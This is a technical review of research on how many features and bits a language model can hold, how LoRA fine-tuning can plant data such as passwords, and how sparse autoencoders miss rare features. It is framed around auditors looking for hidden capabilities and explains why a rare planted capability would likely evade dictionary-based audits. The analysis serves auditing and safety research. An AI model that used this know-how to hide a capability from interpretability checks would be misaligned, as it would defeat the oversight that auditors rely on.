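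For inputs with at most two active features, the full construction needs about √m log m neurons and m log² m parameters, and its results are exact, so layers can be chained. But the required size grows exponentially with the number of active features. Adler and colleagues later found output channels in small networks they had trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that training can at least produce the mechanism.

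The lower bound applies to a design that must be able to produce any list of features, so it does not limit a network that computes one list with a regular pattern. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues constructed a single layer that makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. If each input has its own coordinate, and the number of active features and the error are fixed, the layer's width grows only polynomially in the logarithm of the number of inputs. Specifying "every pair" takes far fewer bits than specifying an arbitrary list of the same length. The figure of 350 million is therefore a limit on unrelated features, and a hidden capability that mostly combined existing features according to a simple rule might use very little of it.

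### How many active features can a layer combine?

Li and colleagues study a related problem, in which many threshold units read ANDs directly from one activation. They ask how wide the activation must be for units covering every possible pair of features to give correct outputs. The required width depends on the units' threshold and on the definition of success. Without interference, an unweighted sum of two features is 0, 1 or 2, so 1.5 is a natural threshold. A slightly lower or higher threshold is better, depending on which kind of error is more likely.

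For 400 million features in 4,096 dimensions, their formulas give these estimates for the largest number of active features:

| Standard of success | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs is close to zero | 11 | 19 |
| All outputs are very likely to be correct | 13 | 21 |

When k is much smaller than m, these four cases require widths of 16, 4, 8 and 2 times k log m, reading across the rows.

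The two standards differ because units share features. If interference makes one feature's reading very large, it can spoil the answers of every unit that uses it. Errors then come in rare bursts, which raise the average without affecting most inputs. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, although the expected number of errors per trial was about 3 × 10¹⁹.

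A width of 4,096 could thus support any of the 8 × 10¹⁶ ANDs that 400 million features allow, provided that no more than about 20 features are active. But the model needs a separate unit for each AND it computes this way, and it has far fewer than 8 × 10¹⁶ units. A model of this size is likely to run out of parameters long before it runs out of directions.

### How much can the weights store?

Some capabilities consist mainly of knowledge, such as a set of instructions or a list of passwords, and it is more useful to measure these in bits than in features. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data to measure how much the models can store.

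The researchers trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A model can't predict random tokens by learning a general pattern, so it has to memorise them. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the model's predictions, and counted the reduction from 704 bits as stored information. The total stored rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models with up to 20 million parameters. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

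Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. The amount a model stores evidently depends on the task and the training, so no single figure applies to all transformers.

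At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 3.6 gigabytes, and at 0.78 bits it would hold about 0.8 gigabytes. These figures estimate the most that training can store in practice. Training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights, so the strict limit is the size of the file, 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A hidden capability would have to share what training can store with everything else the model has learned, but 1% of 3.6 gigabytes is still 36 megabytes, enough for tens of millions of words of well-compressed English.

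A model's parameters also limit how many unrelated directions it can have. Eight billion parameters can store fewer than two million vectors of length 4,096 in full. Approximations take less space, but specifying an arbitrary direction to within a cosine of 0.8 still takes about 3,000 bits, because a list with an entry that close to every possible direction needs about 2 × 10⁹¹⁰ entries. Even if the model used all 16 bits of every parameter for this, it could specify only about 42 million such directions. To have more, it would need a rule that generates many directions from few parameters.

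### Adding content by fine-tuning

Someone who wants to plant a capability usually starts with a finished model. They can fine-tune it with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token measurement on adapters and found that they stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data while increasing the parameter count by little more than half a percent. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

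When Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the outputs, an adapter stored slightly more data on a frozen, randomly initialised model than on a frozen, trained one. An adapter can therefore store arbitrary data even if the model has no useful features to build on. A skill, however, can reuse what the model has already learned, and nobody has a reliable way to convert a skill into a number of bits.

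How much of the capacity gets used depends strongly on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted random codes in an adapter's training data and compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples answers from the model and rewards the good ones. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were correct, so it had almost no correct answers to learn from.

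Reinforcement learning of this kind is therefore a poor way to add a password or a recipe that the model would never produce by chance. It can still strengthen answers the model already produces occasionally. On an addition task that the model usually got right from the start, GRPO stored about a third as much information about the particular training examples as supervised fine-tuning did.

### What one more rare feature costs

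Suppose that a model already has many features, k of which are active at a time, and gains one more along a random direction. The new feature is active with strength s on a fraction p of tokens. When it is active, it adds interference with an average square of s²/d to each existing reading. Averaged over all tokens, that is p × s²/d, compared with a background of about k/d from the features that were active anyway. The relative increase is

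p × s² / k.

For a feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in a billion, in a model with 20 other active features, this comes to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A value that small would have almost no effect on training that lowers the average error.

The new feature can even share a line with an existing one by pointing in the opposite direction, as in Shi and colleagues' example, where a ReLU reads both features correctly unless they are active together and cancel. Suppose a common feature is active on a fraction q of tokens and an independent rare one on a fraction p. Both are active on a fraction pq of tokens, and both readings are then wrong, so the expected number of errors is 2pq per token. Leaving out the rare feature would produce p errors per token, so sharing is better whenever q is below one half. With q = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, sharing makes the common feature's reading wrong on one token in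 100 billion.

Rarity reduces the harm from interference and the benefit of the feature by the same factor, so rarity alone does not lead training to learn the feature. It only means that interference is no obstacle to learning it.

Reading a rare feature reliably is harder, because the other features interfere with its probe on every token. False readings have to be rarer than the feature, or most of its apparent activations will be wrong. At k = 20, a threshold of 0.5 gives a false reading about four times in 10¹³ tokens, so a one-in-a-billion feature is easy to distinguish from noise. At k = 50, the same threshold gives about 3,000 false readings for each real one. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts this to about one false reading for every eight real ones, but the model then misses about 0.3% of the feature's activations.

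A rare feature can also be stronger. Doubling its strength doubles its distance from the noise. It also quadruples the interference the feature causes, but only on the few tokens where it is active. A stronger feature is harder to hide, though, because it is easier to notice if it ever becomes active in an audit.

A model needs the same number of parameters to compute a feature however rarely the feature is active. Ten megabytes of knowledge about a subject that comes up once in a billion tokens still take up ten megabytes. Storage and computation are therefore much more likely to limit a rare capability than crowding among directions is.

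### From bounds to trained networks

These results concern networks that somebody could design, or the limits on any design, and trained networks may fall far short of them. For each of their 40 released matrices, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active, in the worst case, before at least one can no longer be read by any linear rule with an offset. Every matrix reached that point 4 to 40 active features earlier than a random list of the same shape. The calculation concerns only the single worst feature, so typical features may remain readable with many more active.

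The loss function can matter more than the available width. Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on an artificial task. When training minimised squared errors, reliable linear readout failed with a single active feature. When it minimised the fourth power of the errors, which penalises large errors much more heavily, readout didn't fail until about 10 features were active at a width of 400.

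Experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues show how easily researchers can overestimate what a network computes. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the fixed parts of the network had mixed the features in the training target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. In a third study, a network trained on the clean task with squared error handled half the features and dropped the others. When trained with higher powers of the error, it spread each feature over several neurons and handled all 100.

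Computed features can also be readable without the model using them. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random networks already make the AND of every pair of inputs approximately readable.

To apply any of the bounds to a particular model, an auditor would need to know how many features it has, how many are active at once (k) and how later layers read them. An auditor could estimate k by counting the latents that an SAE activates on each token, but the SAE's designer often fixes that number in advance, and the count omits any features missing from the SAE's dictionary.

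## Which features does a learned dictionary find, and which does it miss?

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and its training loss determines which directions get one. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens with strength s, along a direction roughly orthogonal to everything in the dictionary. Whenever the feature is active, the SAE leaves a squared error of s². Averaged over all tokens, the missing latent costs

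p × s².

A latent for the feature can lower the loss by at most p × s², so this product measures how strongly training favors adding the feature to the dictionary.

### A feature that is 10,000 times rarer

Suppose an ordinary feature is active on one token in 1,000, and a feature behind some dangerous capability is 10,000 times rarer, active on one token in ten million. If both have strength 1, their pulls are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Because the loss squares the strength, the rare feature would have to be 100 times as strong to have the same pull.

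The SAE could also use the latent for the ordinary feature. Features vary a little with context, and a second latent that captured 0.01% of the ordinary feature's variance would lower the loss by 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, the same amount as a latent for the rare feature. An SAE trained on general text will probably find many refinements that lower the loss by at least that much.

A training run of 500 million tokens, a common length, would include the rare feature about 50 times. About 2,500 batches of 4,000 tokens would pass between appearances, and each would adjust the latents to fit something else. A feature that never activates during the run has no influence on what the dictionary learns.

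### When only one dictionary fits

Asking what a dictionary misses assumes that there is a correct list to compare it with. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that there is one under certain conditions. They are the same three researchers who proved the limits on reading features with one linear map. Their theorem assumes that:

- every activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions, each with a positive strength, from a total of M;
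- no combination of up to 2K of these directions comes close to cancelling out;
- the features are "rich", meaning that inputs exist for every set of K features, with strengths varied enough that they do not all fall into a few lower-dimensional slices.

Under these assumptions, the only other well-behaved dictionary that can reproduce every activation with M entries and K active at a time is the same list in a different order. No dictionary can reproduce every activation with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

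The case K = 2, where each input activates two features, shows why richness matters. Inputs that activate features 1 and 2 fill out a plane. Another dictionary that uses two entries per input must also cover this plane. A finite number of lines and other planes cannot fill it, so two of that dictionary's entries must span the same plane. Two of its entries must likewise span the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, so the other dictionary must contain that direction too.

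Real features are unlikely to be fully rich. With 10,000 features and K = 20 there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets, and many of them cannot occur, such as any set that includes the feature for cats but not the one for animals. Richness also fails for some capabilities an auditor would worry about. If a skill is only ever active together with the feature for a particular password, the activations contain only the sum of the two directions, and there is no way to separate them from the data.

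### Common features come first

A real SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and it rebuilds activations only approximately. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Rank the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over every feature after the m-th. A dictionary with m entries then recovers feature i if

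pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M.

Roughly, the proof compares the SAE with a dictionary of the m most common features, whose average error is at most about T(m). An SAE with close to the lowest possible loss cannot do much worse than this dictionary. It would do much worse if it misrepresented a feature much more common than T(m), so it must represent every such feature approximately correctly. The proof also assumes that the SAE uses the correct number of active latents and that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other. A second version of the theorem covers parent and child features, such as "animal" and "cat", which break the last assumption.

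As the dictionary grows, T(m) falls and the guarantee covers lower-ranked features. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the directions an SAE finds reappear in larger SAEs. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on about 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 directions, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries of 32,768, the figures were 48.5% and 38.9%.

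They also compared SAEs trained on different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of the directions matched. As a control, they ran principal component analysis on the same collections. This method picks the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and typically about 1% did, so the agreement between SAEs does not come merely from similar data.

More common directions were more likely to persist. In the three largest dictionaries that could be compared with a bigger one, a randomly chosen persistent direction was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

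These results support the principle, but agreement between SAEs is indirect evidence about the model, because SAEs with the same design could share the same mistakes. Also, nobody has yet repeated the tests on the residual stream of a language model, where auditors usually look.

### The far end of the list

For a feature that is active on one token in a billion, the theorem guarantees recovery only when all the features left out of the dictionary, added together, are active less than about once in a billion tokens. How large a dictionary this takes depends on how quickly frequencies fall along the ranking. Suppose that they follow a power law, pᵢ = 1/iᵅ, and take C = 1, which is generous:

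| Exponent α | Rank of a one-in-a-billion feature | Dictionary size at which the theorem guarantees recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,000 | 10⁹ |
| 1.5 | 1 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 | 1 billion | nearly every feature |

If an SAE learned features strictly in order of frequency, its dictionary would need only as many entries as a feature's frequency rank to include that feature. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the required size probably lies between the two columns. That range is enormous, and nobody knows the exponent for a real model.

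Larger dictionaries also need more text. To include 1,000 examples of a feature that occurs once per billion tokens, a training run would need a trillion tokens, 2,000 times the usual 500 million.

A common training trick makes SAEs even more likely to miss rare features. To avoid wasting latents that never become active, designers add a loss term that pushes these "dead" latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. Peng and colleagues treated a latent as dead if it had not been active in the last 512 batches, or about a million texts. A latent that correctly represented a feature found in one text in ten million would count as dead about 90% of the time, and training would tend to pull it towards something more common.

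### Tests with known features

Researchers can measure what an SAE misses by building activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and added up an average of 20 of them to make each activation. In the more realistic of their two settings, the features' frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and set the correct number to be active.

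The experiment covered four popular dictionary designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. All four reached an explained variance of about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, and the dictionaries missed nearly all the rarer ones.

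The uneven feature frequencies in this setup help explain how the SAEs could reconstruct so much with so few correct directions. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. If the SAEs recovered features strictly in order of frequency, TopK found every feature more common than about one activation in 1,100, while the others found only those more common than about one in 35. Explained variance was the same in both cases, so an auditor who knew only that figure could not tell which kind of dictionary they had.

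Rarity is only part of the explanation. In the other setting, Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered only three at a cosine similarity above 0.8, while explaining about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves training less freedom to settle on another set of directions that reconstructs the data about as well.

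Features may also interfere with each other more in the test than in a real layer. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference on a typical reading has a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 0.07 for the same number in 4,096 dimensions.

Crowding can distort the readings even when the dictionary is correct, as it did for the three features that share a plane. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simple SAE with the right directions fully recovers features when they are so sparse that hardly any input activates two at once, but not in general. In one of their examples, the strongest of three features gets a lower reading than the weakest.

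In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more lifelike test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features tend to appear together, and there is a hierarchy in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is. Their standard SAE has 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own latent.

The researchers scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while simple probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The information was therefore present in the activations, but the SAEs extracted it less well than the supervised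 probes did.

Dictionaries that reconstructed activations better sometimes found worse features. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before picking the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's explained variance rose and its recovery fell. It was apparently using the accidental overlaps between features to rebuild activations with the wrong directions.

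Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark. TopK again did best, but Matryoshka, which had led in the original tests, came last. The ranking evidently depends on the settings and on the measure of recovery, so neither study identifies a design that an auditor could simply trust.

Both studies also test only features far more common than those that matter most for a hidden capability. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench have a base frequency of one in 2,000, so each appears roughly 100,000 times in a standard run of 200 million samples. The rarest feature in the test by Korznikov and colleagues is about 30 times more common than one that appears once in ten million tokens.

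### SAEs that are partly random

In a real model nobody has the true list of features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether those measures could tell a properly trained SAE from one that could learn only a little. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

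- **Frozen decoder:** the directions in the dictionary stay at random values, and training adjusts only how the SAE uses them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each latent becomes active stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary.

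The table gives their results for BatchTopK, using the better of two ways of drawing the random directions. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, detects that concept. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

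| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Language models also labeled the latents of the soft-frozen SAE almost as well as those of the trained one. When they used the labels to predict whether a latent would be active on new passages, they were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the trained one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 70% on this test.

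Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result somewhat when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Different baselines come closest on different measures, and none does well on all of them. Fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 of the researchers' statistical comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 to a learned direction, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while the probing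 score was 0.64.

In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any common concept by chance, so a successful edit or a convincing label is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. TopK did very well on artificial data but did not clearly outperform its own random baselines on real activations. The labelling test excluded latents active on fewer than one token in a million, so it could not have shown how well SAEs represent very rare features.

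### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also split a feature into pieces or mix it with others. Peng and colleagues explain this with an imaginary model that has three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat", and text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog".

An SAE with only one latent does best by learning a blend of all three directions, mostly "pet". This latent is active for both animals but does not distinguish them. With two latents, the SAE can learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which reconstruct both kinds of text perfectly with one active latent each, but no single latent is active for both animals. Researchers call this feature splitting. With three latents, the SAE can learn the true features, but it then needs two active latents per text instead of one. If the limit on active latents is too strict, the SAE will learn the split version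 even when the dictionary has room for all three features.

Absorption is a subtler version in which the general latent remains but is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. Peng and colleagues found an example in latents for words starting with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on 88% to 100% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best latent for "a" was still active on every "ah" word in the test, but on only 24% of "ab" words. A separate "ab" latent, whose direction was a mixture of "ab" and "a", was active on the rest. In a dictionary of 131,072, which also allowed four times as many active latents, the general latent's share of "ab" words rose to 95%.

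An auditor who found a latent for "instructions for making weapons" could run into the same problem. The latent might activate on most such instructions but not on one particular kind, because a more specific latent had absorbed it. An inactive general latent would then be poor evidence that the model was not using the feature.

Small dictionaries also merge features that tend to appear together or share a word. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for them. A rare feature could easily be merged into a latent that responds mostly to more common features, and an auditor who labelled that latent from the passages that activate it most would see only the common ones.

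### Disagreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features when their random starting weights are set by a different number, called the seed (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). If SAEs reliably found a model's features, changing the seed would make little difference.

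Disagreement between runs grows with the size of the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues changed the seed, 92% of the directions in a dictionary of 512 had a match in the other run. This fell to 87% for a dictionary of 4,096 and 54% for one of 32,768. The recovery principle predicts this decline, because the extra latents in a larger dictionary go to rarer features, which the training data contain less information about.

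An SAE can need far more training data to settle on its features than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2.2% of the latents closely matched a reference latent in both encoder and decoder. That share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

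Ghosh and colleagues also describe a more reassuring result by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in subspaces that different runs reproduce. On that reading, the runs find the same subspaces but divide them differently. But a latent for a rare capability would probably also contribute little on ordinary text, so an auditor can't safely discard latents for that reason.

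### Estimating what both dictionaries missed

Disagreement between two dictionaries might still be useful, because it hints at how much both have missed. Ecologists use a similar idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 100. If 25 of these carry marks, the marked fish make up about a quarter of the lake's population, which must then be about 400. In general,

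population ≈ first catch × second catch / animals caught twice.

Two dictionaries trained with different seeds can stand in for the two catches, and matching directions for the fish caught twice. The numbers of matches that Peng and colleagues report for one of their embedding models give these estimates:

| Latents in each dictionary | Matches | Estimated number of features | Features missing from both |
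|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 558 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 4,707 | 79 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 60,000 | 12,000 |

The number of features in a model cannot depend on the size of the dictionary, but the estimate grows by a factor of more than 100 as the dictionaries get larger. The estimate from the two dictionaries of 4,096 directions is that only 79 features remain undiscovered, yet the two dictionaries of 32,768 share nearly 18,000 directions.

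The formula fails because it assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch and that being caught once does not make an animal more likely to be caught again. Features are far from meeting these assumptions, since training finds the common ones nearly every time. Suppose a model has 10,000 common features, each with a 90% chance of appearing in any given dictionary, and a million rare ones, each with a 0.1% chance. A dictionary would contain about 9,000 common features and 1,000 rare ones, and two dictionaries would share about 8,100 common features and one rare one. The formula gives 10,000 × 10,000 / 8,101, or about 12,300 features, when the true number is 1,010,000.

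Other errors push the estimate up. If many latents are arbitrary mixtures that differ from run to run, fewer will match, and the estimate will include features that don't exist. The estimate is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum.

With dictionaries of 16,384 features and matches of 26% to 59%, the formula gives a total of 28,000 to 63,000 features. Auditors could make the two dictionaries more independent by training them on different text. But different texts also contain different features, which lowers the number of matches for a reason unrelated to features missing from both. And a capability that is rare in every collection of text would be missing from both dictionaries however the auditors varied them.

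### Would a larger dictionary solve the problem?

Peng and colleagues think many of the known faults of SAEs come from dictionaries that are too small or allow too few active latents, and that these faults go away with scale. Their best evidence is that general features such as "a" reappear in the largest dictionaries, alongside the specific ones. The latents for "a" and for the two-letter beginnings that start with it also become more distinct. The median cosine between them falls from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072, which is close to what separate features would give.

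Korznikov and colleagues' results support a more pessimistic view. Three of their four designs failed even with a latent available for every feature, so having enough latents does not ensure that a dictionary finds the features. The usual measures also do little to alert an auditor to such failures. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not reject the method.

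The two views are closer on rare features than they seem. In both sets of results, SAEs find the most common features first, and neither gives reason to expect that any dictionary researchers have trained so far contains a feature that appears once in a billion tokens. Scaling should make an auditor's picture of common features more complete and more stable. To find very rare features, researchers would have to increase the dictionary size, the amount of text and the number of active latents, all by amounts that depend on an exponent nobody has measured. A larger dictionary will also raise explained variance, but that doesn't show whether the part that remains unexplained matters to the model.

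A remedy that probably takes fewer resources is to change the SAE's training text. The pull p × s² depends on how common a feature is in that text. If a feature appears once in ten million tokens of general text but once in 1,000 tokens of text about nerve agents, it would be an ordinary feature for an SAE trained on the nerve-agent text. This works only if the auditors already suspect the subject and the text they collect activates the feature.

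Auditors who don't suspect anything specific could instead select unusual activations automatically. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. These SAEs rebuilt ordinary activations less well than SAEs trained on a random sample of the same size, but language models could label their latents more accurately in 79% of comparisons. The researchers did not measure whether these SAEs found rare features that the others missed.

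## Does the part a dictionary leaves unexplained do any work?

An SAE's residual is whatever it fails to reproduce, the activation minus its reconstruction:

e = h − ĥ.

Researchers sometimes call the part of a model's activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained "dark matter." Auditors who search the labels of latents never examine it, which matters only if the model's later layers use it.

### How large is the residual?

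Shi and colleagues collected published figures for real models:

| Model | What the researchers measured | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, a middle layer | Variance of activations | At most 35%, at each of three dictionary sizes |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance of activations | 31% with 16,000 latents, 22% with a million |
| An 18-layer model | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | 39% |
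| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts without a satisfying explanation, in the researchers' own judgement | About three quarters |

The Gemma figures come from a curve fitted to the unexplained share of variance, 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. The curve implies that no dictionary explains more than 81.4% of the variance, but this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured. The 18-layer figure is for a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what parts of several layers will output. When each layer had its own transcoder, with the same total size, 63% of the weighted paths ran through the unexplained part.

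These percentages have different denominators, so nobody can convert one into another. Another common measure, loss recovered, compares how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and when they remove it altogether. The result depends on how they remove it. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, the SAE has recovered 98%. If the researchers instead use the average activation and the loss rises only to 7, the same SAE has recovered 96%.

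None of these measures counts the features an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE could explain about two thirds of the variance while recovering only three of 3,200 features.

Two SAEs can also have the same error and lose different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with a two-dimensional example. Two reconstructions are each off by 0.5, one in the first coordinate and the other in the second. Their squared errors and sparsity are identical, but a probe that depends on the first coordinate works better on the second reconstruction. Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with an extra loss term for preserving what linear probes can read. These SAEs lost 10.6% to 11.4% less of that information than ordinary ones, with almost exactly the same reconstruction error, though some individual readouts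 got worse.

### Small components can have large effects

Variance is a poor guide to what the model uses. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues estimated how small changes in an activation affect the chance of producing each word in the vocabulary, which gave them a direction for each word. They then split each concept's vector into the best combination of 16 such directions and a remainder. The combination typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for the matching part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

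The experiment shows that a component with a small share of the variance can largely determine an answer. It doesn't show that SAEs miss such a component, because it didn't split activations with an SAE. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

A dictionary can also use many latents to represent a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one site in a model had no effect on its output after the first token. An ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to that direction, while an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's output, assigned two.

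### The predictable part of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* whether a sparse autoencoder's error has any structure. They fitted a linear regression to predict the error from the original activation, using 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 models, and tested it on another 97,000.

If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction w, and w is orthogonal to everything else, the error from leaving it out is (w·h)w, where h is the activation. This error is linear in h, so the regression would predict it perfectly, whereas it could not predict random errors.

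Engels and colleagues say in summary that a linear regression can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). Individual scores ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared norm. Shi and colleagues add that the vector score is an average over coordinates, so it may not equal the share of the total error that the regression explains.

SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but that alone does not explain the predicted error. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

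Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error, and it behaved differently from linear error in several tests. They trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's residual. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. At the two middle layers they studied most closely, bigger dictionaries with the same number of active latents reduced linear error but left nonlinear error roughly constant. At other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat.

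To find out whether the model uses either part, the researchers added each one back to the reconstruction and ran the model. Each restored a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so later layers depend on both. However, this test averages over ordinary text, so it provides very little evidence about features that hardly ever appear there.

Later work mostly supports the idea that general SAEs miss learnable structure. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller residual on such text than general SAEs did, and that less of that residual was linearly predictable. We would expect this if the general SAEs had missed ordinary medical features.

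The residual, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, seems to matter about as much as any realistic change of the same size. It had looked unusually damaging because replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a fairer comparison, moving the activation along the difference between two random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations. Most of the gap disappeared, although the result depended on the layer.

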